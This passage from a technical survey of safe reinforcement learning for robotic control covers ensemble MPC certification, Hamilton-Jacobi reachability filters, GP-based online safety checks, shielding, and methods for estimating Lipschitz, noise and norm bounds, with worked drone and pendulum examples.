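*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) replaces the error bound with an ensemble of five neural networks. Each network predicts the next state and its covariance, and the planner builds a separate tube of ellipsoids from each network's predictions. When the learner proposes an action, the planner searches for the closest action that keeps all five tubes within the constraints and leads them into the terminal set. If it finds none, it continues with the previous plan, as SafeMPC does.

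The safety argument assumes that the tubes contain the true path, but the method does not prove this. The ellipsoids extend only one standard deviation from the prediction, so even if a network's normal distribution were exactly right, its first ellipsoid would contain the next state 39% of the time with two state variables and 9% with four. The differences between the networks may cover some of the remaining error, but five networks trained on the same data can all be wrong in the same way.

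The terminal set is also an estimate. It starts as a set built from the initial states in data that a safe controller collected. Later, with a delay of several training rounds, it becomes the convex hull (the smallest convex set containing them) of all states from which the planner has found a solution. Nobody checks that this hull is invariant, and a state added because of a model error can make later unsafe plans look safe.

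Gronauer and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a pendulum, a cart with a pole, a two-joint arm and a drone with 12 state variables. For each task they began with 8,000 samples from a safe controller, which is less than three minutes of data at 50 samples per second. The method broke the constraints much less often than most of the five other reinforcement learning algorithms they tested, although one of them did about as well on the drone. Adding a physical model with parameters that were 20% off cut violations by roughly another factor of ten, to zero on the pendulum and almost zero on the drone. Larger ensembles also led to fewer violations in the pendulum tests.

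The solver typically failed to find a plan in at most 2% of time steps, but in the worst case on the two-joint arm it failed in about 39%. After enough failures in a row, the program turned the constraints into penalties, which ends the guarantee even if all the assumptions hold. Every entry of the feedback matrix was 0.5 on all four tasks instead of being adapted to each system, although the tube stays narrow only if feedback makes deviations shrink. To keep the planning problem solvable in reasonable time, Gronauer and colleagues limited the networks to 20 neurons per hidden layer and constrained at most two state variables.

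## Worst-case reachability and safety filters

A tube shows whether one plan stays safe under the disturbances. Another plan might stay safe where that one fails, so a failed check does not prove that the state is dangerous. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability classifies every state at once by computing the largest set of states from which some way of acting keeps the system safe against the worst allowed disturbance. It also gives the action to take at the edge of that set.

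### A game between controller and disturbance

Let the state change at the rate $\dot x = f(x,u,d)$, where $u$ is the action and $d$ is a disturbance of size at most $w$. The safety margin is $l(x) = g(x) - h$, so a state is safe when $l(x) \ge 0$. The controller chooses actions to keep the smallest margin along the path as large as possible, and an imaginary opponent chooses disturbances to make it as small as possible. If both play perfectly from state $x$, the outcome is the value function

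$$V(x) = \inf_{\beta}\;\sup_{u}\;\inf_{t \ge 0}\; l(x_t).$$

Here $\beta$ is the opponent's strategy, which can depend on the controller's actions so far but not on future ones. Wherever $V(x) \ge 0$, the controller can satisfy the constraint forever. A controller that can withstand the worst sequence of gusts within a given bound can also withstand any other sequence within that bound, including real gusts, which are not chosen to cause a violation.

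On a grid with short time steps, the computation starts from $V_0 = l$ and repeats

$$V_{k+1}(x) = \min\Big\{\, l(x),\; \max_{u}\,\min_{\|d\| \le w} V_k(x') \Big\},$$

where $x'$ is the next state. After one round, the value is negative at states that are already unsafe and at those from which the opponent can force a violation in one step. Each further round looks one step further ahead, and the values can only fall. When they stop changing, they equal $V$. Stopping earlier gives a set that may be too large, because it is safe only for the number of steps computed so far. In continuous time, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation.

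The slope of $V$ then gives the safe action,

$$\pi_{\text{safe}}(x) = \arg\max_{u}\,\min_{\|d\| \le w} \nabla V(x) \cdot f(x,u,d),$$

which raises $V$ as fast as possible, or lets it fall as slowly as possible, under the worst disturbance. $V$ does the job of a barrier function, but the engineer doesn't have to guess its formula.

### How the disturbance bound shrinks the set

Suppose a drone flies straight up and down between a floor at 0 metres and a ceiling at 2.8 metres. Full thrust accelerates it upwards at 5 metres per second squared after subtracting gravity, and a disturbance can change the acceleration by up to $w$. If the drone is at height $y$ and falling at speed $s$, the worst disturbance pushes it down until it stops. The lowest height it reaches at full thrust is

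$$y - \frac{s^2}{2(5 - w)}.$$

The state is safe if this height is at least 0.

| Disturbance bound $w$ (m/s²) | Height needed to stop from 2 m/s | Fastest safe descent at 1 m | Size of the safe set for descending states, relative to $w = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 m | 3.2 m/s | 100% |
| 1.5 | 0.57 m | 2.6 m/s | 84% |
| 3 | 1.00 m | 2.0 m/s | 63% |
| 4.5 | 4.00 m, above the ceiling | 1.0 m/s | 32% |
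| more than 5 | no height is enough | none | 0% |

The safe set shrinks gradually as $w$ increases to 5 and is empty for any larger $w$. Above 5, a steady downward push overpowers the motors, so even a drone that starts out hovering or climbing eventually hits the floor, whatever its initial height.

### Overriding the learner at the edge

A safety filter lets the learner act freely inside the safe set and takes over at its edge:

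$$\pi(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the learner's action} & \text{if } V(x) > 0,\\ \pi_{\text{safe}}(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The state moves continuously, so it can leave the set only by crossing the surface $V(x) = 0$, where the safe action keeps $V$ from decreasing. The proof holds for any learner, even an untrained neural network. Control engineers call this filter "least restrictive" because it intervenes only where safety requires it.

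The proof assumes that the filter reacts instantly. In the example with $w = 1.5$, suppose the drone is falling at 2 metres per second when the learner switches off the motors. With gravity at 9.8 metres per second squared, $V$ can fall by about 9 centimetres in a hundredth of a second. A filter that checks 100 times per second would have to intervene while $V$ is still about 0.09. Shih, Meier and Rai, in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, require $V(x) \ge \varepsilon$ for some $\varepsilon > 0$ to allow for discretization errors.

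The filter could instead make the smallest correction that keeps $V$ from falling. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) prefer the full safe action because it gives the largest predicted increase in $V$, which leaves more room for error if the model is wrong.

### Learning the bound and checking it in flight

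Akametalu, Fisac and colleagues combined this kind of filter with a GP in *Reachability-based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2014). Their algorithm learned the unknown part of the dynamics, recomputed the safe set as data arrived and checked the model while the system ran. They tested it on a simulated cart with a pole and on a real quadrotor. Fisac and colleagues extended this work in their later framework and proved that, under certain conditions, the system stays safe even if part of the model is wrong.

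Fisac and colleagues treat the disturbance as an unknown function $d(x)$ of the state. The difference between the measured acceleration and the model's prediction gives a noisy reading of $d$. A GP fitted to these readings gives a mean $m(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$. The 95% interval $m(x) \pm 1.96\,\sigma(x)$ replaces the fixed bound $w$, and they solve the game again with these intervals.

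These intervals are pointwise, so they may be wrong at many states. Fisac and colleagues prove that correct intervals on a single level surface of $V$ are enough for safety. For any level $\alpha$ between 0 and the current value of $V$, the drone has to cross the surface where $V(x) = \alpha$ to get below that level. If the interval contains the true disturbance at every state on this surface, the safe action can keep the drone inside the set $V(x) \ge \alpha$ forever, even if the model is completely wrong nearer the floor.

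The filter can't observe which of these surfaces has correct intervals. Ideally, it would compute the probability that at least one does and override the learner when this probability becomes too low. But the numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at a time, which made a useful estimate difficult. In their experiments, Fisac and colleagues therefore used a check that takes less computation. It finds the probability $\lambda(x)$, given all readings so far, that the disturbance at the current state lies in the interval used to compute $V$.

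For example, suppose the interval is $m \pm 1.96\sigma$ and new readings shift the GP's mean by $\sigma$ without changing its standard deviation. Then $\lambda$ drops from 95% to 83%, and a shift of $2\sigma$ reduces it to 48%. With a threshold of 80%, the filter takes over once the shift exceeds about $1.1\sigma$ and steers towards higher values of $V$. The learner regains control when $\lambda$ rises back above the threshold. The region where the learner may act effectively shrinks immediately, while solving the game again can take seconds or minutes. The faster check guarantees only that $V$ does not start to fall at the current moment, with a probability of at least $\lambda$, and gives no probability of staying safe for the whole flight.

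### The quadrotor flights

Fisac and colleagues tested the parts of the framework in three experiments on vertical flight. The safety analysis used only two state variables, height and vertical speed.

In the first, the learner began in mid-air with all its weights set to zero and had to follow a target that alternated between 1.5 and 0.1 metres. The disturbance bound was fixed at ±1.5 metres per second squared. The drone went into free fall until the filter commanded full thrust, and it then hovered just above the ground. For a while, the filter and the learner kept switching control, which slowed learning because the algorithm needed data on the results of its own actions. After about 40 seconds the learner made the drone climb, and by 60 seconds it was roughly following the target. The filter then intervened only during fast descents, and the drone never crashed.

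The second experiment started with the same bound but let the GP update it. The first update, based on 10 seconds of data, produced a safe set that was too large. The drone soon measured disturbances close to the limits of the new intervals, and the online check repeatedly stopped it from approaching the ground. A second update, based on 20 seconds of data, produced a set smaller than that one but larger than the original, and the check did not intervene again.

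In the third experiment, Fisac and colleagues switched on a fan after about 45 seconds, disturbing a lighter drone most strongly near the floor. The fixed bound of ±2 metres per second squared had been more than wide enough until then. The drone hit the ground repeatedly without the online check, but with the check it detected the change and stayed out of the affected region. The theory does not fully cover this result because it assumes that the disturbance depends only on the state, whereas the fan made it change over time. The flights show that the filter and the check can work on real hardware, but they are too few to estimate how often either would fail.

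### Learned value functions

Solving the game on a grid quickly becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. Shih and colleagues cite a computation that took three days for four state variables, and describe exact solutions as intractable above five. Reinforcement learning can instead approximate $V$ with a neural network, because the recursion resembles an ordinary value update with a minimum over time in place of a sum of rewards. But if the network is wrong by up to 0.1, an unsafe state with a true value of −0.05 may look safe.

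Shih and colleagues use the learned policy rather than the learned value to decide when to intervene. They train a safety policy in simulation for many combinations of masses and other physical parameters. During operation, the program samples parameters that fit the data so far and simulates the safety policy from the current state. The learner may act if the estimated safety margin stays above $\varepsilon$. This method can handle errors that depend on the action, as when a robot arm lifts an object of unknown weight. The framework of Fisac and colleagues assumes for simplicity that the action and the disturbance affect the system separately. In simulated tests of Shih and colleagues' method, a quadrotor with eight state variables and a three-link arm with six avoided obstacles reliably. The simulations used to check safety during operation cover only sampled parameters and a limited time,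 so they don't prove that the real system is safe.

### Certifying a learned set afterwards

Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, recover a deterministic guarantee after training. They consider reach-avoid problems. Let $r(x) > 0$ inside the target and $c(x) > 0$ where the constraints hold. Their value function satisfies

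$$V(x) = \max_{u}\,\min_{d}\,\min\big\{c(x),\; \max\{r(x),\, \gamma V(x')\}\big\}, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks later margins without changing their sign, so $V(x) > 0$ exactly when the system can reach the target safely. Without $\gamma$, the equation can have several solutions, some of which give the wrong set. If $\gamma$ times the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics is below 1, $V$ is Lipschitz continuous. The network's training error fell quickly in this case.

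The trained network is still only an approximation, so Li and colleagues certify a ball of radius $\varepsilon_x$ around a starting state as follows.

1. They simulate the learned policy for $T$ steps without disturbances and record the states $\bar x_t$ and the actions.
2. They bound how far the true state can be from the recorded one:
$$\Delta_t = L_x^t\,\varepsilon_x + L_d\,\varepsilon_d\,(1 + L_x + \dots + L_x^{t-1}),$$
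where $L_x$ and $L_d$ are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics for changes of state and disturbance, and $\varepsilon_d$ is the disturbance bound.
3. They look for a step $t$ at which $r(\bar x_t) > L_r\Delta_t$, with $c(\bar x_\tau) > L_c\Delta_\tau$ at every step up to and including $t$. Here $L_r$ and $L_c$ are the Lipschitz constants of $r$ and $c$.

If such a step exists, the recorded actions bring every state in the ball safely to the target under every allowed disturbance. $\Delta_t$ is given by the growth formula for tubes with a starting radius of $\varepsilon_x$. The proof doesn't use the learned value function, so a badly trained network can't make a certificate false, though it may leave few states to certify.

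The second method uses second-order cone programming, a type of convex optimization that standard solvers handle efficiently. It replaces the ball of radius $\Delta_t$ with linear upper and lower bounds on the dynamics and searches directly for the worst state they allow. Li and colleagues tested both methods on a race between two drones with 12 state variables in total. One drone had to overtake the other and fly through a gate within 0.3 metres of its centre. The other drone's acceleration was uncertain by 0.1 metres per second squared.

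Suppose each step lasts 0.1 seconds, so that $L_x \approx 1.05$ and $L_d\varepsilon_d \approx 0.01$. With $\varepsilon_x = 0.1$, the Lipschitz method gives $\Delta_{15} \approx 0.42$, which is too large to certify a flight through the gate after 15 steps, even if the recorded path goes through its centre. The cone program accounts for the disturbance acting only on the other drone. It bounds the overtaking drone's sideways error at about 0.18, so a path through the centre passes the check. The Lipschitz method is faster, but both could run ten times per second in the experiments.

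The table gives the share of simulated runs with random disturbances that reached the target safely. The second task was a highway manoeuvre with ten state variables. Each baseline figure is the best result among the constrained reinforcement learning algorithms tested.

| Starting states | Drone race, Li | Drone race, baseline | Highway, Li | Highway, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the learned set | 88.9% | 80.1% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
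| In the set certified by cone programming | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 94.5% |

In the drone race, about one in nine runs starting from the learned set failed, so certification made a difference. On real drones, the policy succeeded from all 50 certified starting states, but this count excludes a few crashes that Li and colleagues attributed to low batteries or motion-tracking failures, which a certificate for the model doesn't cover.

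The time needed for one certificate grows polynomially with the number of state variables, but the number of balls needed to cover a region grows exponentially. The method is therefore more practical for checking the current state during operation than for mapping the entire safe set.

### Shielding with a GP and a backup policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) avoids computing the largest safe set. Its method uses a linear backup policy, a small invariant set for that policy, and dynamics learned with a GP. Before each action, the filter, called a shield, predicts what would happen if the learner acted once and the backup policy then took over for $N$ steps. It approximates each predicted state by a normal distribution and draws an ellipsoid around it. If all ellipsoids satisfy the constraints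 and the last one lies inside the invariant set, the learner may act. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

The learner can leave the invariant set whenever it has a predicted way back. If each check allows a failure probability of $\epsilon_t = 10^{-4}$, the probability of staying safe over 1,000 steps is guaranteed to be at least 90%. Verifying the same per-check failure probability with random simulations instead would take about 46,000 runs per action for 99% confidence.

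The theorem requires a well-calibrated GP and predictions very close to normal. Its ellipsoids are also too small for the stated probability, because Goodall and Belardinelli set their size with the formula for a single variable. With four state variables and $\epsilon_t = 10^{-5}$, an ellipsoid misses about 0.11% of the distribution, over 100 times the intended share. The error is smaller for a box-shaped constraint, because each face adds at most $\epsilon_t$ at each predicted step, but the proof still has to sum over the faces and steps. The backup policy must also keep the system in the invariant set for every possible sensor error. Normally distributed errors are unbounded, so a linear controller can't satisfy this condition exactly.

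In tests on ten simulated tasks, the shielded learner had no violations at the end of training. On seven of them, it earned or tied for the highest reward among the perfectly safe methods, although two of its competitors knew the exact dynamics. It did violate constraints early in training, because the GP was not yet well calibrated, so the tests support safety only after a learning phase. Because the algorithm begins with data from random actions, a real robot would need another source of initial data.

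On the largest task, a hopping robot with 11 observed variables, the shield intervened at every step, so only the backup policy ever acted. The robot still stayed upright and collected the full survival reward. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that performance in practice depends heavily on the backup policy and the size of its invariant set.

### Whether a filter limits what the learner can achieve

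Frequent overrides slowed learning in the first quadrotor flight. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a perfect filter need not lower final performance, though engineers often assume that filters do. Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest set in which some policy can keep the system safe forever with probability one. An action is safe if every possible next state lies in $\Omega^*$. A perfect filter leaves safe actions unchanged and replaces every other action with a safe one.

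The main idea of the proof is that the filter doesn't change the best reward a safe policy can achieve. The filter never changes the actions of a safe policy, so the learner can do at least as well with the filter as the best safe policy does without it. It can't do better, because any policy combined with the filter is itself a safe policy. An algorithm that converges to the best policy in ordinary environments also does so here, because it can treat the filter as part of the environment. The filter must stay in place after training, since the learned policy may still propose unsafe actions.

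The theorem requires that training start inside $\Omega^*$, that rewards be bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter change over time. If a GP updates the filter, the last condition holds only once the updates stop. The filter also has to use the exact $\Omega^*$. If the drone's disturbance never exceeds 1.5 but the filter uses a bound of 3, it forbids descents faster than 2 metres per second at a height of 1 metre, although 2.6 would be safe. The best achievable reward on a task that rewards fast descents is then lower, however long the learner trains. The theorem doesn't bound how long convergence takes.

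Oh and colleagues tested two imperfect filters on a simulated car with more than 40 observed variables. One used a learned value function. The other simulated each proposed action, followed by a learned fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car could come safely to a stop. In five training runs on each of two tasks, the simulating filter had no violations. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than CPO or a standard algorithm that ended the episode after a violation. Both filters matched or exceeded the two baselines' final rewards, and the simulating filter also sped up learning on one task. The violation counts cover only the training of the task policy, which began after the filters had learned in the simulator. The simulating filter could also predict the car's motion exactly, which a filter on a real car could not do.

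## Finding the constants and reducing conservatism

Most of the theorems take the slope limit $L$, the noise bound $E$, the disturbance bound $w$ and the norm bound $B$ as given, so the engineer has to determine them. A value that is too low invalidates the proof, and one that is too high shrinks the certified set.

### Physics and simulation

For a mechanical system, the equations of motion often give $L$ directly. The simulated pendulum in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* is a rod of length $l$ and mass $m$. In one time step, gravity and a motor torque $u$ change its angular speed by

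$$\Big(-\frac{3g}{2l}\sin\theta + \frac{3}{ml^2}\,u\Big)\Delta t.$$

With $l = 1$ metre, $m = 1$ kilogram and $\Delta t = 0.3$ seconds, this change has a slope of at most 4.41 with respect to the angle and exactly 0.9 with respect to the torque. If the engineer knows only that the mass is between 0.8 and 1.2 kilograms, the bound on the slope with respect to the torque has to be 1.125, which is the slope for the lightest rod.

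Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, name high-fidelity simulation as a second source for the Lipschitz constant. A simulator lets the engineer try unsafe settings and measure the safety function's slope everywhere, for a range of masses and friction coefficients. The resulting constant holds for the real robot only if the robot's safety function is no steeper than the steepest simulated one. If the simulator leaves out a mechanical stop, for example, the real function may jump where the simulated one is smooth.

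A disturbance bound $w$ can come from the strongest wind in which the drone will fly, or from the gaps between predicted and measured states in a flight log. These gaps also include sensor noise. If each measured state is off by up to $E$ and the model has Lipschitz constant $L$, noise alone can produce a gap of $(1+L)E$. The largest gap in the log does not bound future disturbances, because a log from calm days contains no storm gusts.

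### Estimating a slope limit from data

Most methods for estimating $L$ build on a formula that Strongin published in 1973, according to Huang (2023), in *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning*. It takes the steepest slope between any two measurements and multiplies it by a safety factor $r$:

$$\hat L = r \max_{i \ne j} \frac{|y_i - y_j|}{\|z_i - z_j\|}.$$

Without noise, no observed slope can exceed $L$, so with $r = 1$ the formula gives either $L$ or an underestimate. A larger $r$ may correct an underestimate, but the data don't determine how large $r$ must be.

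Wood and Zhang (1996) replaced the guessed factor with a statistical extrapolation. Their method draws a batch of random pairs of points, records the steepest slope in the batch and repeats this many times. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the recorded maxima and uses the distribution's upper limit as the estimate of $L$. This estimate can be higher than every observed slope, but a fitting error can also put it below the true constant.

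Noise can also make the estimate too large. Two readings with errors of $+E$ and $-E$ at a distance $s$ change the slope by $2E/s$, which is 2 for $E = 0.05$ and $s = 0.05$, and 10 for $s = 0.01$. With more data, some points lie closer together and the estimate can grow without limit. For bounded noise, the usual correction subtracts $2E$ from each difference $|y_i - y_j|$ before dividing. This gives the smallest $L$ consistent with the data. For the earlier function $1 - x^2$, it was 1.16 instead of 3.

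Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, proved how many measurements any method needs. They consider a cube with sides of length $M$ in $d$ dimensions and functions whose second derivatives are at most $K$ in size. To estimate $L$ to within $\varepsilon$ for every such function, even from noise-free readings, a method needs at least

$$n \ge \Big(\frac{MK}{20\,\varepsilon}\Big)^d$$

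measurements, with distance measured in the ordinary way. For $M = 1$, $K = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 25 in two dimensions, 15,625 in six and 244 million in 12. With normally distributed noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and randomly placed measurements, the number grows like

$$\frac{\sigma^2 M^d K^{d+2}\ln(MK/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^{d+4}}.$$

In six dimensions, halving the tolerance multiplies the number of measurements by about 64 without noise and by more than 1,000 with it. (The noisy result strictly concerns finding a place where the function is almost as steep as it gets.)

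Their algorithm matches both rates. It divides the cube into cells, fits a plane to the readings in each cell by least squares and uses the slope of the steepest plane as its estimate. Its computing time grows linearly with the number of readings, whereas Strongin's formula compares every pair. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) instead estimates a probability density for the slopes. In its worst-case analysis, halving the tolerance multiplies the number of random samples by $2^{2d-1}$ in $d$ dimensions, or 2,048 in six.

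### The circularity

A safe learner can't sample the whole domain. Estimating $L$ may require readings from unsafe settings, but the learner needs $L$ to decide which settings are safe.

Estimating the Lipschitz constant from observed slopes can fail badly for $1 - x^2$, because the function is flat around the safe starting point. Suppose the first two settings are 0 and 0.30, and the readings are 1 and 0.91, so the observed slope is 0.3. Even if the learner doubles this to 0.6, the second reading with $E = 0.05$ appears to certify every setting within $0.86/0.6 = 1.43$ of 0.30. That includes the whole interval up to 1.5, where the true value is −1.25.

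*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) states the general problem that data cannot give an upper bound on $L$ when some inputs are unsampled, because $L$ is the steepest slope over all inputs. Data can give a lower confidence bound, which approaches $L$ as more data are collected. Accepting a higher error rate for this bound makes it exceed $L$ more often, but does not guarantee that it will.

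The slope limit $L$ only has to hold in the safe region, which makes the problem a little easier. On a straight line from a safe measured point to an unsafe one, a continuous function must cross the threshold. If $L$ is valid up to that crossing, the cone from the measured point is at or below the threshold there, so it certifies nothing further along the line. For $1 - x^2$, the learner can use $L = 2$, the steepest slope between 0 and 1, rather than 3. It still needs a slope limit that holds at safe points it hasn't visited.

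A limit $K$ on the second derivative can supply this. Suppose the engineer knows that $K = 2$ and the readings are exact. The average slope between 0.85 and 0.90 is 1.75, and the slope within that interval can differ from the average by at most $K \times 0.05/2 = 0.05$. The slope is therefore at most 1.80 at 0.90, and at most $1.80 + 2 \times 0.60 = 3.0$ at 1.5. Huang and colleagues obtain a valid upper bound from data similarly, by adding a correction proportional to $MK/n^{1/d}$ to their estimate. But the engineer must still find $K$, which also depends on how the function behaves where the learner has not measured it.

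*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* suggests starting with an overestimate of $L$ and lowering it until exploration makes reasonable progress, without going below the true value. This is hard to do because the safe data don't show when the estimate becomes too low. Offline data from an earlier controller or a similar robot are a better basis for the estimate, provided they cover regions at least as steep as those the learner will enter.

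### Slope limits for neural networks

When the function is a neural network, such as a learned policy or Lyapunov function, the engineer knows every weight and can compute a guaranteed upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. The simplest method multiplies the norms of the weight matrices, where a matrix's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Common activation functions never increase distances, so the product is a valid Lipschitz constant.

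It can also be far too large. Consider a network with one input and two ReLU units,

$$f(x) = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x) = |x|.$$

The two-unit network for $|x|$ has two weight matrices, each with norm $\sqrt 2$. Multiplying the norms gives a Lipschitz bound of 2, while the true constant is 1. The bound is loose because it allows both units to add to the slope at once, but their slopes have opposite signs and only one unit is active at a time. Ten copies of this network in a row still compute $|x|$, so the true constant remains 1, but the product of the norms grows to 1,024.

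Tighter methods take the activation functions into account. For the small network, trying all four combinations of active and inactive units gives slopes of 1, −1, 0 and 0, so the bound is exactly 1. The number of combinations doubles with each added unit, and computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for simple networks. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* therefore uses convex optimization, which gives a guaranteed upper bound without checking every combination. Huang also describes computing the gradient on a grid of inputs and taking the largest. This is fast, but it can miss a steep place between grid points, so it doesn't give a certificate.

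A loose Lipschitz bound makes verification require much more computation. In the earlier Lyapunov example, the policy had a Lipschitz constant of 3 and the grid check used $L_{dv} = 10.8$. If the product of norms gave a bound of 30 for the same policy, $L_{dv}$ would rise to 70.2, and a four-dimensional grid would need about 1,800 times as many points. None of these methods gives the Lipschitz constant of the real system, because a network trained to imitate a robot can be smoother than the robot.

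### Estimating the norm bound

An engineer can picture $L$ as a limit on how much clearance a drone could lose when one controller gain changes by 0.1. The RKHS norm bound $B$ has no such physical meaning, partly because it depends on the kernel as well as on the function. For example, the bump $f(x) = e^{-x^2/2}$ has a steepest slope of 0.61, but its norm under a squared exponential kernel of lengthscale $\ell$ is $\big(\ell\sqrt{2 - \ell^2}\big)^{-1/2}$.

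| Lengthscale of the kernel | Norm of the same bump |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.66 |
| 0.5 | 1.23 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 1.4 | 1.89 |
| 1.42 | infinite |

Changing the lengthscale from 1.4 to 1.42 removes the function from the space, so no $B$ is large enough to bound its norm. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that engineers can't currently derive a reliable bound on this norm from the knowledge they usually have.

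In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) estimate $B$ from data while the learner explores. In each round, their algorithm generates random RKHS functions that agree with the readings up to noise and computes their norms. It discards a few of the largest norms and uses the largest remaining one as $B$. A binomial formula determines how many it may discard. A recurrent neural network supplies a second estimate that can only make the choice of $B$ more cautious, so the proof doesn't depend on the network.

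The theorem guarantees, with confidence $1-\kappa$ over the random functions drawn, that the estimate is at least as large as the true norm with probability at least $1-\gamma$. For $\kappa = 0.001$, it requires 89 random functions when $\gamma = 0.1$ and 920 when $\gamma = 0.01$.

However, the theorem assumes that the norm of the true function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. The probability $1-\gamma$ is therefore an average over many possible functions, as it is for a GP's Bayesian interval. If the robot's safety function has a narrow dip that the generator rarely produces, the estimate can be too low on every run. The engineer also chooses the range from which the generator draws its coefficients, and a wider range tends to produce larger norms. This assumption is still easier to judge than a numerical bound on the norm, which is hard to interpret,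 because the engineer can plot and inspect the generator's functions.

An earlier version of the method, *PACSBO* (2024), also introduced local norms. A function that is complicated elsewhere in the parameter space may be simple around the current settings, and a smaller local $B$ gives a larger certified set there. *PACSBO* left the safety proof to later work, and Tokmak and colleagues provided one the following year. They used their algorithm to tune controllers in physics simulators and on a real inverted pendulum.

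### Shrinking the margin without giving up the proof

Learning only the part of the system that a known physical model doesn't predict is one of the most effective ways to reduce conservatism. Suppose the pendulum's mass is between 0.9 and 1.1 kilograms and the engineer subtracts the model's prediction for 1 kilogram. The full dynamics can have a torque slope of up to 1.0, but the remaining error has a slope of at most $0.9\,(1/0.9 - 1) = 0.1$. The gravity term cancels because it doesn't depend on the mass. At a torque 0.5 away from the nearest measurement, the uncertainty falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The model can be wrong as long as the bound on its error holds for every mass in the range.

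A second option is to use different slope limits in different places. For $1 - x^2$, the limit is 1 between 0 and 0.5 and 2 between 0.5 and 1. Starting from a reading of 1 at setting 0 with $E = 0.05$, the lower bound falls to 0.45 at 0.5 and reaches zero at 0.725, whereas the single limit of 3 certified settings only up to 0.317. The proof adds up the largest possible change over each interval, so it is as strict as before, but the engineer has to justify each local limit.

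Slope limits can also differ by direction. Suppose a safety function changes by at most 0.2 per unit of one controller gain and 3 per unit of another, and a reading is 0.3 above the threshold after subtracting $E$. A single constant has to be about 3, which certifies a disc of radius 0.1. Separate limits certify a diamond that extends 1.5 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second, with nearly ten times the disc's area.

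State-dependent noise bounds help most when the sensor is accurate near the boundary of the safe set. Suppose a distance sensor has an error of at most 2% of the true distance and works up to 10 metres. A single bound for the whole range has to be $E = 0.2$ metres, so a drone that must stay 0.5 metres from a wall needs a reading of at least 0.70 metres. With the proportional bound, the true distance is at least the reading divided by 1.02, so a reading of 0.51 metres is enough. If the error were largest near the wall, a state-dependent bound would not reduce the margin there.

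### Sampling the noise instead of bounding it

For some sensors, an engineer can simulate the noise more easily than bound it. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, use the scenario approach, a method that replaces an unknown worst case with the worst of many random samples. In round $t$, the algorithm draws $m_t$ noise values from the assumed distribution and takes the largest absolute value as the bound $\bar e_t$. If there is only one unknown function, $m_t$ has to satisfy

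$$(1-\nu)^{m_t} \le \frac{6\kappa}{\pi^2 t^2}.$$

With confidence $1-\kappa$, the real noise in any round exceeds its bound with probability at most $\nu$. For $\nu = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0.001$, the algorithm needs 71 samples in the first round and 171 in round 200. The noise may depend on the setting and have heavier tails than sub-Gaussian noise.

The GP's confidence multiplier then becomes

$$\beta_t = B + \sqrt{\lambda/\eta}\;\sqrt{\bar e_1^2 + \dots + \bar e_t^2},$$

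where $\eta$ is the noise variance that the GP assumes and $\lambda < 1$ depends on where the learner has measured. With $B = 1$, $\eta = 0.01$ and noise of at most 0.001, $\beta_t$ is at most 1.1 after 100 rounds. In exchange, the engineer has to know the noise distribution well enough to draw samples from it, and still has to know $B$.

The theorem states that the whole run is safe with probability $1-\nu$, but the proof has a gap. It requires the noise bounds to hold simultaneously in all rounds so far, while the scenario argument covers each round separately. With $\nu = 0.1$ and independent noise, the probability that all bounds hold over 20 rounds could be as low as 12%. The actual risk is probably much smaller, because the formula uses only the sum of the squared bounds, and most errors are well below their bounds. For a run of 200 rounds, setting the failure probability in each round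 to $0.1/200$ would close the gap. This would require up to 36,000 samples per round, which a computer can usually draw almost instantly.

In one synthetic test, Tokmak and colleagues used heavy-tailed noise that grew with the setting. Their algorithm stayed safe, while a standard method violated the constraint. But they gave the standard method a noise parameter of $10^{-5}$, and at a setting of 0.1, the actual noise had a standard deviation more than 2,000 times as large. The comparison therefore mostly shows the effect of a badly wrong constant. They also tuned two parameters of a simulated robot arm for 200 rounds without a violation.

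### Sampling whole functions

In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) avoid both $L$ and $B$ by sampling candidates for the unknown function. The engineer chooses building blocks $\varphi_r$, such as cosines or kernel functions, and a distribution for their random coefficients $c_r$. Each sample is a function $\sum_r c_r\varphi_r$. The algorithm subtracts randomly drawn noise from the readings, then changes the sample's coefficients as little as possible to match the result. The lowest and highest sampled values at each setting are the bounds.

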